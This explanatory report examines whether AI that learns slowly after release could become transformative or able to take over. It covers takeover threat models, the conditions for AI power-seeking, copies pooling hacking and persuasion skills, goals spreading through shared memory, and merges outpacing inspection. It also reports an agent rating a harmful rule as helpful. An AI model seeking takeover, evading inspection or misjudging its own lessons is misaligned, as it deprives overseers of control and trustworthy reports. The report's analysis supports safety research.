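# Could an AI that learns slowly after release become transformative or able to take over?

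## What it means for a deployed AI to keep learning

Deployment-time learning is lasting change in what an AI system knows, can do or tends to do, caused by the system's use after release. Researchers more often call it continual learning. Most AI models do not learn this way. The developer trains, tests and releases a model, which then stays the same until a newer version replaces it. Some deployed systems now keep part of what they learn, in stored notes or in changes to the model itself, and researchers are working on systems that would keep more.

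An AI that keeps learning after release might improve very little in a week, but it could run for years with many users. The question is whether small gains over that time could turn a system that was harmless at release into one that changes the world about as much as industrialisation did, or into one that could take control away from people. Researchers call the first transformative AI and the second takeover-capable AI.

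### What happens to a correction

A large language model, the kind of AI behind most present-day assistants, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next piece of text. Numbers called weights determine how the function behaves. Training starts with more or less random weights and runs the model on enormous amounts of text, and later on tasks with feedback. After each batch, the training process adjusts the weights slightly to bring the outputs closer to the wanted ones. By the end, the weights contain whatever the model has learned about subjects such as grammar or customs law. The developer normally doesn't change them after release.

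Suppose a freight company buys an assistant built on such a model to answer customers' mail and draw up delivery schedules. One Monday a dispatcher tells it that the Rotterdam depot closes at four on Fridays, not six. While that session stays open, the correction sits in the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time, and the rest of the morning's schedules come out right. The correction has changed the model's input but not its weights. When the session ends, the window empties, and on Tuesday the assistant again books a lorry into Rotterdam for half past five on Friday.

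The developer could retrain the model with the correction included. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, calls retraining expensive and slow, and no developer would do it for one depot. There are two cheaper ways to make the correction last. The assistant can write it into a memory store, which is a set of notes, files or other records outside the weights that the system writes in one session and reads in later ones. On Tuesday the software around the model looks up whatever the store holds on Rotterdam and puts it into the context window ahead of the dispatcher's request. Or the system can make a weight update, which changes some of the model's own numbers in response to the correction so that it no longer needs a note.

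A note records one fact in plain language. The dispatcher can read, fix or delete it, but it helps only if the software finds it at the right moment. A weight update can also change how the assistant handles other tasks. After enough updates, the assistant might get better at allowing for closing times at every depot, or worse at something unrelated, and nobody can tell which by looking at the weights.

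In *Real AGI*, Seth Herd, who spent two decades studying how the brain performs complex cognition, likens the context window to working memory, stored text to episodic memory (the memory of particular events), and weight updates to general knowledge and habit. The comparison is loose, but it helps explain why giving an AI stored notes may not make it skilled, just as a thick binder of notes does not make a new dispatcher an experienced one.

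### Levels of learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), sort systems by where change occurs. A frozen system does not adapt at all, even from one message to the next. With in-context learning, a system accumulates information during a session and loses it when the session ends. Storage-based learning adds an external store that later sessions can read, while the weights stay fixed. Parameter-based learning changes the system itself, usually its weights, though the category also includes changes to how an agent's components fit together. One system can combine several of these kinds of learning. With storage-based or parameter-based learning, a developer can also choose whether each user's copy learns separately or all the learning goes into one central system, which determines whether what is learned from one user reaches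 others.

In their notation, *z* is the system's internal state, which contains everything inside the system that could affect the next output, including earlier messages, stored notes and the weights. When an input *x* arrives, the system picks its output at random, with odds that depend on both *z* and *x*. It then updates *z* using the input, its output and any outside feedback. If the dispatcher asks the same question on Monday and Tuesday, and *z* has changed in between, the likely answers have changed too. In a frozen system, *z* keeps its starting value, so the same question has the same spread of likely answers for every user, whenever they ask it.

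People usually use "frozen" a little more loosely, for a model whose weights do not change after release and which carries nothing from one session to the next, even though it adapts within a session. This report uses the term that way from here on. In-context learning therefore falls outside deployment-time learning in most cases, because it does not last. It starts to matter when sessions run very long, since an assistant that kept one session open for six months would have six months of memory. Much current work is at this lower end. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

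The state *z* is far too large to inspect directly, so Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by a much shorter behavioural profile. The profile consists of capabilities, which are what the system can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do. They treat factual knowledge and affordances, the tools and permissions that let the system act, separately. For the freight assistant, planning a route under ten constraints is a capability, and tending to admit to customers when the company caused a delay is a propensity. Rotterdam's closing hour is factual knowledge, and permission to book lorries without sign-off is an affordance. An increase in any of these can make the assistant more powerful, but not every increase is learning. For example, giving the assistant the company's bank login adds an affordance without teaching it a skill.

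The assistant's actions also affect its later inputs. Customers reply to the letters it writes, and its choice of which database to query determines which facts it sees. Two copies that were identical at release can therefore become different over time, and a test done at release describes only their starting state.

### Effective learners and slow ones

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (2026), a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, Subramani and Arike call an agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. This definition is easy to meet and close to yes-or-no. They then give three criteria for how effective a learner the agent is: it should undergo lasting updates constantly, learn useful knowledge and skills efficiently from them, and not lose the abilities it already had in the process.

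That last condition concerns catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old learning. This is different from the context window being cleared when a session ends. For example, a month of weight updates on Dutch freight mail might leave the assistant unable to write a decent letter in French. Some forgetting doesn't rule out learning, since people forget things too. All three conditions are matters of degree.

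A slow learner is a deployed AI whose lasting gains from experience are small over days or weeks, so they could matter only if they add up. A system can be slow in quite different ways, and the differences matter a good deal.

A deployed AI may learn little from each experience. For example, a scheduling assistant might need five hundred corrected schedules to learn that depots close early before public holidays, where a person would need two. Running many copies can make up for this, provided that something combines what they learn. If ten thousand copies each meet one such case a day, together they meet five hundred in a little over an hour.

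A deployed AI may also learn slowly because it updates rarely. A system that learns from its accumulated experience once a quarter could learn a lot in each update and still show no change in most weekly checks. Its average rate of learning over the year could be slow even though it changes quickly on the day of an update.

A deployed AI may instead learn only within a narrow range. The assistant could get better at Rotterdam schedules every day for ten years and never get better at anything else. More copies and more years do not help unless there is spillover, where practice at one task improves performance at another. Spillover does happen in ordinary training. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite the finding that including computer code in a model's original training data improves its reasoning in natural language. That finding does not settle whether a deployed system's daily work would produce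 much spillover. Of the kinds of slow learning, narrow learning looks the hardest to overcome through scale alone.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a coding agent keeps a notes file. On Monday it breaks a project's build by using the wrong version of a library, works out why, and writes the reason down. On Thursday it reads the file and avoids the mistake. This is storage-based learning, and it counts even though the agent's weights have not changed. Subramani and Arike describe such files as early forms of continual learning that already exist. If a programmer instead reads through the agent's failures and writes the file herself, she does most of the learning, and the system improves only as fast as her time allows. Subramani and Arike treat this as a less effective form of the same thing, because human effort is limited and slow.

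A user's one-off fine-tuning is easier to rule out. Fine-tuning is extra training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. If the freight company pays once to fine-tune the assistant on two thousand old letters, the weights change permanently. Pacchiardi and colleagues still exclude this case because they are interested in continuous and autonomous adaptation, whereas here a person decided to run the training and it then stopped. The exclusion seems right for the question of slow growth, since a single change can't accumulate.

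Scheduled retraining on user logs is harder to classify. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* describes a hypothetical in which the AI company Anthropic collects successful sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, uses them to train its next model, and releases a new model every month. As the title indicates, the post does not count this as continual learning, and Pacchiardi and colleagues also exclude new versions from the provider. The exclusion is reasonable because the developer chooses the data and has a natural point at which to test the result before anyone uses it.

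But the definition at the start depends on what causes the change, and when each monthly model inherits what users taught the one before, use after release is plainly part of the cause. A series of such models can accumulate gains much as a single model could. The interval between models can also shrink from a month to a few hours, with no obvious boundary in between. Subramani and Arike mention that Cursor, which makes coding tools, has updated its model Composer from production data as often as every five hours.

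Retraining should probably count as deployment-time learning when experience from use drives it and the developer releases updates routinely, without treating each changed model as a new product that needs a fresh decision. Updates every few hours would nearly always count, but a yearly flagship model trained mostly on new material, with some user logs mixed in, would not. Monthly retraining falls in between, so anyone arguing about slow growth should say whether they count it.

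### Transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the term in 2016. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives a rough definition and a detailed one. Roughly, the term means AI that sets off a transition on the scale of the agricultural or the industrial revolution, or a bigger one. In detail, it is AI that meets at least one of these descriptions:

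- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

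Karnofsky points out that neither definition strictly implies the other. The descriptions about science and jobs concern what the AI could do, while the rough definition concerns its effects, so a system might meet the descriptions years before it meets the rough definition.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that readers take the phrase to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business talk, which is much smaller than what he intends. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than any associated with the Black Death or the two world wars.

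Even so, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. The objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to slow growth than to a sudden breakthrough, because no single release marks a gradual change. The description in terms of jobs and wages is the easiest to check.

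### Takeover-capable AI

Takeover-capable AI is AI that could, if it tried, take control from humans and keep it against their resistance. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the older phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for nearly the same idea. He explains it as, roughly, the ability to kill or disempower all humans if the AIs try. He distinguishes the unilateral case, in which a single AI agent could take over even without other AIs' cooperation.

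To count as able to take over, an AI must be able to keep control as well as take it. An AI that seized one company's servers for a weekend would not qualify if governments, once alerted, could shut it out. More generally, an AI has not reached the threshold if plausible action would still be enough to stop it once everyone learned of the danger and had a few months to act.

Herd (2025), in *Will LLM agents become the first takeover-capable AGIs?*, also distinguishes takeover from people voluntarily ceding control. A commenter there pointed out that people might hand over control believing they could take it back, then discover that they could not. By the definition above, that is a takeover only if the AI worked to bring it about.

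A system can be transformative without being able to take over. One of Karnofsky's examples of transformative AI is a system that speeds up progress in particular, highly important areas of science but remains limited elsewhere. If such a system designed batteries and catalysts in a closed laboratory, it could transform the world economy and still have no means of holding power against anyone.

An AI could also be able to take over without being transformative. It might be excellent at breaking into computers and manipulating people, in a world with poor defences, but very bad at science and most jobs. If it never tries to take over, no transition happens and it is not transformative. If it tries and succeeds, it probably becomes transformative immediately, as the main driver of a very large change.

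Whether an AI can take over also depends on how strong the defenders are and what the system can reach. The freight assistant, which has access to one company's timetable, would be closer to being able to take over if it ran with identical weights inside a power grid's control software and had permission to install code. A system can therefore cross the threshold without learning anything, because somebody widened its permissions. If defences improve faster than the system does, it can also learn steadily and never reach the threshold.

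Whether an AI could take over depends partly on the AI its defenders have. If we assumed that nobody else had powerful AI, even a modest system held by one state or company might count as able to take over, given time to build on its lead, and the term would stop being useful. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) notes that things might already be very different by the time the biggest challenges arrive. This matters a great deal for an AI that learns slowly, because by its fifth year other AI may have raised or lowered the threshold it has to reach.

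### Being able and wanting to

A system capable of taking over might not try to. The International AI Safety Report 2026, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, states that loss of control becomes more likely if AI systems have goals that conflict with those of developers, users or society. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some call it implausible.

Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out what an AI would need, besides power, to rationally attempt a takeover. It has to make plans and carry them through, and know enough about the world to see a route to takeover. It also has to care about outcomes over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and serve its goals. An AI that only needs to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that lasts longer than that. Finally, its incentives have to favour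 trying on balance, which depends on how likely success is, how much better success would be than the best peaceful alternative, how bad failure would be, and whether the AI has inhibitions against what it would have to do along the way, such as lying.

Carlsmith observes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. On that assumption, even slight ambition is enough to motivate an attempt, and the AI can find a way around almost any inhibition. When success is doubtful, the choice to attempt a takeover is much less clear-cut. A slow learner that started out unable to take over would probably spend a long time with some chance of success but a large chance of failure. Its goals and its aversion to failure would therefore matter more than they would in a system that was overwhelmingly powerful from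 the start. Both could change during that time, because the updates that make the system more capable may also change how it tends to behave.

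## The argument that small gains add up to dangerous capability

A slow learner may be harmless at release, so anyone who thinks it could become transformative or able to take over has to explain how it gets there when nobody sets out to build a stronger model. Several writers have defended parts of such an explanation, mostly with quicker learners in mind. Put together, the argument has five premises:

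1. Developers will give deployed AI systems lasting learning, because it pays.
2. Some of what the systems gain will persist.
3. Persistent gains will build on each other, so that what a system has learned helps it learn or do more.
4. Many copies of a system will be able to pool what they learn.
5. Nothing will stop the growth below the threshold.

If all five premises are true, some system that was harmless at release eventually becomes transformative or able to take over. The argument needs every premise except pooling, since a single agent might become that capable alone if it ran for long enough. Someone who gave each of the other four an 80% chance and treated them as independent would put the conclusion at about 41%. But they aren't independent. If gains build on each other, learning is worth more money, so developers will be more eager to add it. Large gains are also easier to notice,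 which makes it more likely that somebody intervenes.

### Why developers would add learning

Herd makes the commercial case in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.) He asks what it would be like to employ someone with dense anterograde amnesia, who keeps old knowledge and skills but can't form new memories. This person could manage simple office tasks by following written instructions. But even data entry has typical errors and odd cases. An ordinary clerk notices them after a while, or learns them from a single remark, such as a supervisor's warning that people tend to swap two fields. With the amnesiac, the supervisor has to keep adding to the instructions. Herd says that developers of AI agents were doing much the same when he wrote, and that it was maddening.

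Herd adds that an agent that solves a hard problem and then forgets the answer has to repeat the computation next time, and may not find the answer again. Forgetting also hurts long projects, because the agent can lose track of which subtasks it has finished.

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) that competition discourages companies from holding back a model that learns mainly from use, because the model would gain less experience. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If Mythos had learned from its users, it would have missed four months of learning, and a rival with a worse model on release day could have caught up. Patel also expects companies to subsidise customers who let a model train on their work, and perhaps to keep the best models from customers who refuse.

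This premise has the best support of the five, but it concerns learning of any kind, not specifically learning across many subjects. A freight company will pay for an assistant that learns its depots' hours and its customers' habits, but it gains nothing more if the assistant also gets better at chemistry or hacking.

Developers might also find it cheaper to train skills into a model once than to have every copy learn them on the job. Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, accepts this for common tools such as web browsers but thinks most jobs depend too heavily on knowledge of a particular company for this to work. If he is wrong, AI systems will still improve, but in developers' training runs before release, so the argument about slow learning will apply to little of that improvement.

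### Whether gains last and build on each other

To persist, a gain has to survive the end of the session, later learning, and often the replacement of the model. Suppose the freight assistant learns 100 useful lessons a week and forgets 2% of its stock each week. The stock stops growing at 5,000 lessons, when the assistant forgets 100 a week, as many as it learns. For gains to keep adding up, the amount forgotten has to stay small even as the stock grows. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, recent findings suggest that interference between new and old learning may not be a fundamental obstacle.

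Developers also replace their models, currently after months rather than years. A successor can read the old model's notes, but it can't simply reuse the old model's weight updates, because those changed numbers inside a different model. The developer would have to train the successor on the old model's outputs or on records of its work.

Even gains that persist may add up without compounding. A system that gains 1% of its original ability every week has 3.6 times that ability after five years, while one that gains 1% of its current ability every week has about 13 times as much. Nobody can measure general ability on such a scale, but the example shows how much long-term growth depends on whether gains compound.

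Small gains compound when one lesson makes the next one easier to learn. If the assistant learns to read customs codes, it can start learning from customs documents it couldn't learn from before. Learning closing times doesn't compound, because the thousandth is as hard to learn as the first. Wrong lessons can also compound, because an agent that trusts a bad rule will draw further bad lessons from it. In *Continual Learning Bench*, a set of tests in six fields from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks, agents frequently overfitted to immediate observations, treating what they had just seen as a general rule.

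Patel describes another way for gains to build on each other, through competition for customers. The best model attracts more users and harder work, which give it more to learn from, so it improves further. He concludes that the returns to being ahead will accelerate once deployment becomes part of training. This loop could run even if the model got no better at learning, but it depends on customers moving to the leader. Patel also expects switching to become hard, because a company that changed models would lose an assistant with months of experience of its business. That would help a leader keep its existing customers but make it harder to win new ones.

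A system might keep improving even if it starts with serious gaps in its abilities. Replying to Herd on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov suggested that an AI that can use tools reliably but cannot come up with important new ideas might keep a loop of AI research going with established methods, and might eventually develop the missing ability without human input. But he thought the gap could cancel out the AI's speed advantage, so that human-led research would move faster. In that case, the limited system might still cross the threshold, but only after another AI had.

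If gains persist but don't build on each other, a single agent working as a freight assistant just becomes very experienced at that job. A fleet of agents might still become more capable than that by combining many kinds of experience.

### What pooling adds

Patel's December essay bases its account of pooling on a conversation with the AI researcher Beren Millidge. In this account, agents learn different jobs, then bring what they have learned back to a "hive mind" model, which trains on all of it in batches. People can't pool what they learn this way, so an experienced dispatcher can give a colleague advice but can't pass on twenty years of judgment.

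In November 2025 Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence. Patel said that if copies of one model learned every job in the economy and merged what they learned, the result would function as a superintelligence, even if no AI ever worked on improving AI software. Patel called this "explicitly your vision", because Sutskever had just compared the system he envisions to a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Sutskever was less committed to the idea of merging. He thought broad deployment would probably bring rapid economic growth, but he expected companies to specialise, with one very good at litigation, for example, and another at a different complicated field. Each would have spent so much on its own learning that rivals wouldn't want to repeat it.

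Patel objected that a company with a head start could set a copy to learn every job. Sutskever agreed that this was a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition against it. Patel's argument seems stronger. The effort of repeating somebody else's learning may keep rival companies in separate fields, but one company's copies don't have to repeat each other's learning if they can pool it.

Merging on this scale could make a system transformative even if none of the gains built on each other. A model with ordinary competence in several thousand jobs might meet Karnofsky's description in terms of jobs and wages.

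But each extra copy will probably add less. In Patel's example of a fleet of AI consultants, the first thousand copies each learn a lot from their work and the next thousand learn less. He doubts that the millionth sees anything important that the other 999,999 missed. He guesses that learning may follow a power law in the number of copies. If it grew with the square root of that number, for example, going from a thousand copies to a million would multiply what the fleet learns by about 32 instead of 1,000. Returns may diminish more slowly in research than in consulting, because rare observations can matter a lot in research.

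Both men were talking about AI that learns quickly. Sutskever meant AI that learns as well as a human, which he put 5 to 20 years away. If each copy learns slowly, there must be enough copies to make up for it, and a commenter on Patel's December essay suggests that they could more than do so. If an AI needed 1,000 times as much data as a person to get good at a job, 20,000 copies that perfectly pooled what they learned would still learn it about 20 times as fast as a person.

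The commenter adds that a fleet couldn't learn to win wars this way, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. No system gets to practise takeovers repeatedly either, but ordinary work includes some parts of a takeover. Security firms can use agents to break into computers with the owners' permission, and sales departments can use them to persuade customers. A fleet could become very good at those parts and still have no experience of combining them against people who were trying to stop it.

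### Whether anything stops the growth

The claim that nothing will stop the growth is the weakest part of the argument, because many unrelated things could make it false. The system's method of learning might be too shallow to take it further. A developer or government might test it and withdraw it, although many existing techniques assume a single, unchanging model, as the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out. A newer model might replace it, or other people's defences might improve faster than it does.

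The argument is stronger because only one system has to become dangerously capable. If thousands of learning systems are running, nearly all of them can stall or fail a test and the conclusion can still be true. But the system with the most users, and so the most to learn from, is also likely to be the one people watch most closely. An obscure system attracts less attention but has fewer copies to learn with.

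Patel himself doesn't expect the first company with continual learning to pull far ahead. In the December essay he predicts that early versions will be partial, that competitors will soon figure out how they work, and that human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years. He gives the leader's advantage more weight in his later essay. The two positions are partly compatible, because a rival can copy the leader's learning method without getting the leader's experience. But if the returns to experience diminish as quickly as he thinks, the rival can do without most of it.

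If weak learning comes first, its dangers will probably also arrive more slowly, and people will see some failures while the systems are still easy to correct. But that stage could be short. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning through weight updates may be closer than people commonly assume. Without the claim that nothing stops the growth, the argument supports only the conclusion that some system would cross the threshold if nothing stopped it.

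### One agent, a shared store and merged weights

If the freight assistant runs for ten years as a single agent in one company, it will probably learn through notes. Patel calculates that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when more than about 2,400 requests share the same weights at once, and that one user with personal weights might need over a hundred times as much computing for the same work. A very large company could afford its own version.

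The assistant's gains can persist, and a few may build on each other, but it has nobody to pool them with. A human dispatcher learns more from each day and still can't overthrow a government after forty years in the job. An AI can make up some of that difference by working around the clock and reading every message the company has ever sent, but those messages are about freight. A long-lived agent would be more worrying if it could choose what to practise. Herd judged in 2025 that agents were too incompetent to direct their own learning, but he didn't think anyone should count on that lasting long.

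If ten thousand assistants in one logistics group share a memory store, they can easily pool what they learn. When one copy finds out that a port's booking system rejects container numbers with spaces in them, every copy can look this up a few minutes later. It is less clear whether such gains build into skill. Patel imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it once, writes notes for the next, and leaves. He argues that no sequence of notes, however long, would let a newcomer play well at the first attempt, because at some point the experience has to go into the brain.

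The example slightly understates what a memory store can do, because agents can save programs as well as advice. A program that plays the tune lets every later copy produce the music without learning the instrument. So a fleet with a shared store could accumulate a lot of ability in work that software can do, but much less in work that requires judgment nobody knows how to write down.

In a third version, the developer merges weight updates from all ten thousand copies every night, so what one copy learns can become a skill that all of them share. Patel concedes that merging many separately updated versions may be harder than updating one customer's weights, though he expects developers to manage it eventually. If the copies worked in many industries, one model could end up with the abilities of a security tester, a negotiator and a logistics planner, even though no customer had asked for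 the combination. Its goals might change too, because strong continual learners could, as Subramani and Arike note, get most of their training from data that nobody selected with alignment in mind.

The argument is therefore strongest when weights are merged. Merging also gives the developer a single place to intervene, because it handles every merged version before the copies receive it. Nightly merging would leave only hours for testing. Patel suggests monthly or quarterly risk inspections instead of one large check before release, but at that rate about 30 to 90 nightly merges would occur between inspections.

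### The analogy with human culture

Human history may seem to support this argument. Human brains have changed little over tens of thousands of years, yet people went from stone tools to spacecraft because each generation kept much of what earlier ones had learned and added to it. Most individuals added very little. Many copies of a slow-learning AI might make similar progress, and much faster, since one copy can pass a finding to all the others within minutes.

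The comparison works well for knowledge that people can write down, such as a recipe for steel, but badly for skill. Brains have changed little from one generation to the next, but each brain changes enormously during its lifetime, as a child spends many years learning to speak, calculate and eventually do a job. Patel's line of saxophone students shows what culture would be like if nobody could learn this way. Frozen models that pass notes to each other are therefore a poor match for human generations. Merging weights or training each new model on records of its predecessor's work is a better match.

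Culture also had the outside world to correct it. If a farmer's theory about planting was wrong, the crop failed. Copies of an AI that learned mainly from their own conclusions could settle on a mistake, build on it, and get worse over the years. Deployed systems get some correction when customers complain or programs crash, but they get less in work such as business strategy, where bad advice may take years to show.

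Early humans also started with very little accumulated knowledge, so they had many easy discoveries to make. A language model has already learned from much of what people have written. It can still pick up the unwritten knowledge of particular workplaces, which is plentiful but mostly narrow, or discover things that nobody knows, which is hard. The AIs making these discoveries would also resemble each other more than people do. Sutskever doubted that copies of himself would add much to his research, since the value lies in people who think differently. Patel expects AIs to become more varied once they learn from different experience, but merging their weights might remove some of that variety.

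Culture made humanity powerful without giving any one person the power to subdue everyone else. Similarly, pooled knowledge would bring a fleet of AI copies closer to a takeover only if enough of them acted together. Acting together may be easier for copies than for people, because copies start with the same weights and because goals and values could spread between them through a shared memory store, a possibility that *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) raises.

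## Whether learning from use adds up in practice

The argument for slow growth depends on gains from experience lasting and helping to produce more gains. Researchers have tested this mostly with agents that write notes for themselves, and less often with agents that rewrite their own code or weights. Nearly all of these experiments have produced at least one higher score, but the scores measure quite different things.

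Suppose the freight assistant handles bookings better six months after release. It may have learned Rotterdam's hours and one dispatcher's habits, which wouldn't help at another company. It may have become better at booking lorries anywhere, including at depots it has never dealt with. Or it may have become better at planning in general, and therefore also at writing software or designing an experiment. People often call all three self-improvement, but only the third, a gain in general ability, directly supports the argument. The other two help only if something pools such gains across a very large number of jobs.

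Most of the experiments also use benchmark tasks that a program can grade, so the agents get clearer feedback than a deployed assistant usually would.

### Changing the stored text

In an established system called ACE, the model attempts a batch of training tasks, then reads the records of its attempts and any feedback. It labels the lessons it used as helpful, harmful or neutral, and writes new ones. ACE adds the new lessons to a list called a playbook, and the model sees the whole list with every later task. The model's weights never change. ACE merges nearly identical lessons but never deletes any.

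Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, tested whether such playbooks help. They used two Qwen models, with 27 billion and 9 billion weights, and a Gemma model with 31 billion. In the AppWorld benchmark, the agent writes code to operate nine apps. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a described product, and in ALFWorld, it does household chores in a text-based world. They compared each model with a playbook to the same model without one, on tasks that had not been used to write the playbooks.

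The team tried eleven combinations of model, benchmark and feedback, and grew three playbooks for each. Of the eleven first playbooks, five helped, two made little difference and four did harm, which the team defined as lowering the score by more than 5 points. In the best result, the larger Qwen model's score on ALFWorld rose from 74.9% to 97.5%. On AppWorld, another playbook lowered the same model's score from 78.4 to 8.8. Sometimes a different task order, together with chance in the model's own attempts, produced a harmful playbook instead of a helpful one. In one case, three playbooks from the same training tasks led to scores of 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0, compared with 78.4 without a playbook.

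One harmful group of lessons included the rule that, when finishing a task, the agent should "always pass a concrete, non-empty string literal as the answer argument". Many AppWorld tasks expect no answer, but the larger Qwen model gave one on 69.0% of those tasks when shown such rules, compared with 37.5% otherwise. The model had labelled the rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. Trimming playbooks by the agent's own labels left three of the four harmful first playbooks still harmful.

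The freight assistant could easily make the same mistake. If it gave itself a rule to always promise customers an arrival time, its letters would look more helpful, and it might keep labelling the rule a success even when nobody had booked the lorries and customers were left waiting.

Pham and colleagues replaced the agent's judgement with an experiment. They sorted each playbook's lessons into eight blocks by topic. On every practice task, a coin flip for each block decided whether the agent would see it. If *y* is the agent's score and *z* is 1 when a particular block is present and 0 when it is absent, the block's effect is

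E[*y* | *z* = 1] − E[*y* | *z* = 0],

which is the average score with the block minus the average score without it. Because chance alone decides which other blocks appear, their effects average out. The team kept the blocks with a positive estimated effect, up to a length limit. It then compared the trimmed playbooks, the whole playbooks and no playbook on fresh practice tasks, and used whichever scored best.

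Across ACE and a second system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, agents averaged 54.1 with no playbook, 55.5 with the whole playbook and 66.9 with whichever option had done best in testing. So agents gained an average of 1.4 points from using everything they had written. Most of the benefit came from choosing by test results, which requires someone to supply practice tasks with a measurable outcome.

The team also built new ACE playbooks using up to ten passes over the training tasks instead of at most five. This is the study's closest test of whether gains continue. The table gives average scores for the nine combinations that the team tested with both limits. For AppWorld, the model that wrote the lessons was given either one pass-or-fail result for the whole task or the result of every test.

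| Model and benchmark | No playbook | Whole playbook, usual growth | Whole playbook, longer growth | Chosen by testing, usual growth | Chosen by testing, longer growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 78.4 | 19.2 | 64.0 | 77.6 | 86.3 |
| Qwen 27B, AppWorld, every test | 78.4 | 57.1 | 46.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| Qwen 27B, WebShop | 44.4 | 60.3 | 61.1 | 63.1 | 65.1 |
| Qwen 27B, ALFWorld | 74.9 | 89.7 | 83.6 | 97.5 | 98.5 |
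| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 19.8 | 21.7 | 28.2 | 40.1 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 9B, AppWorld, every test | 19.8 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 40.3 | 32.3 |
| Gemma 31B, AppWorld, pass or fail | 70.6 | 48.8 | 67.4 | 69.8 | 73.6 |
| Gemma 31B, AppWorld, every test | 69.9 | 70.5 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 71.6 |
| Gemma 31B, ALFWorld | 50.6 | 84.3 | 87.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 |

Whole playbooks did better after longer growth in five rows and worse in four. With testing, the average over the nine rows rose only from 70.2 to 70.8. That looks like levelling off, but the comparison is rough because the longer playbooks came from new runs, and runs vary a lot. The extra passes also repeated the same training tasks, and new tasks might have taught the agents more.

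*Hippo* (2026), which proposes a way to merge and prune an agent's memories, describes a clearer reversal. The memory systems it compared against improved at first as their stores grew, but later did worse than an agent with no memory.

In those ACE tests, the playbook stopped changing before the final evaluation. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLink-Bench*, tested agents that could keep learning. The tasks come in streams of 9 to 32, and later tasks can depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might receive a standard for grading evidence, get a correction to part of it some tasks later, and then have to grade new cases without being given the standard again. Each agent worked under three conditions. "Reset" wiped its files and notes before every task. "Frozen" kept them but switched off any learning step after a task. "Evolving" kept them and let the agent learn, if it could.

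The comparison between the last two conditions matters most. Hermes, an agent running on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, reviews its notes and saved skills as it works. On tasks that depended on remembering facts and rules, it scored 68.4 when frozen and 74.8 when evolving. On tasks that called for a practised skill, such as coding or data analysis, it scored 51.1 when frozen and 65.0 when evolving. Tasks for the same skill had different inputs and required different outputs, so remembering old answers would not have helped much. This is fairly good evidence that an agent can use what it stores to get better at a kind of task it has practised.

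But Chen and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive. Their runs used several software versions and were not guaranteed equal budgets. The paper also gives no estimate of how much scores vary between runs, which is a serious gap given how much luck affected the ACE playbooks. Results varied between agents and subjects, and improvement on some tasks did not necessarily extend to others.

Few of the benchmark's tests could detect a gain in general ability. Only four of its 54 final tests of a practised skill use a different benchmark from the one practised on, for example a financial-data task after practice in analysing tables. The runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash did not include those four.

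Agents may be poor at keeping notes partly because developers have not trained them to do it. *OPD-Evolver* (2026) trains models to choose useful memories, act on them, write new ones and retire old ones. On four benchmarks, its models with 4 billion and 9 billion weights did better than current memory systems and were competitive with a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. A developer does this training, so it is not learning from use. But it could make what a system learns after release more useful, so the present failures may not be permanent.

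### Changing the agent's code

An agent consists of a model and the software around it, which researchers call a harness or scaffold. The harness contains the model's instructions, the tools it can call and the rules for retrying after a failure. These are all text and code, so a model that can program can try to improve them.

In May 2025, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It began with an archive containing one simple agent. In each round, the system picked an agent from the archive, used a model to study that agent's failures and propose a change, and had the agent make that change. It tested the new version on programming tasks and added it to the archive if it still worked. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The final score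 was lower when the researchers removed the archive, and also when they held fixed the part that makes the changes.

In this case the gains accumulated, since every new agent started from the code of an earlier one. They may also have compounded a little. Changing an agent's code is programming, so an agent that programs better should be better at making the next change. The result was weaker when the part that makes the changes was held fixed, which fits this explanation.

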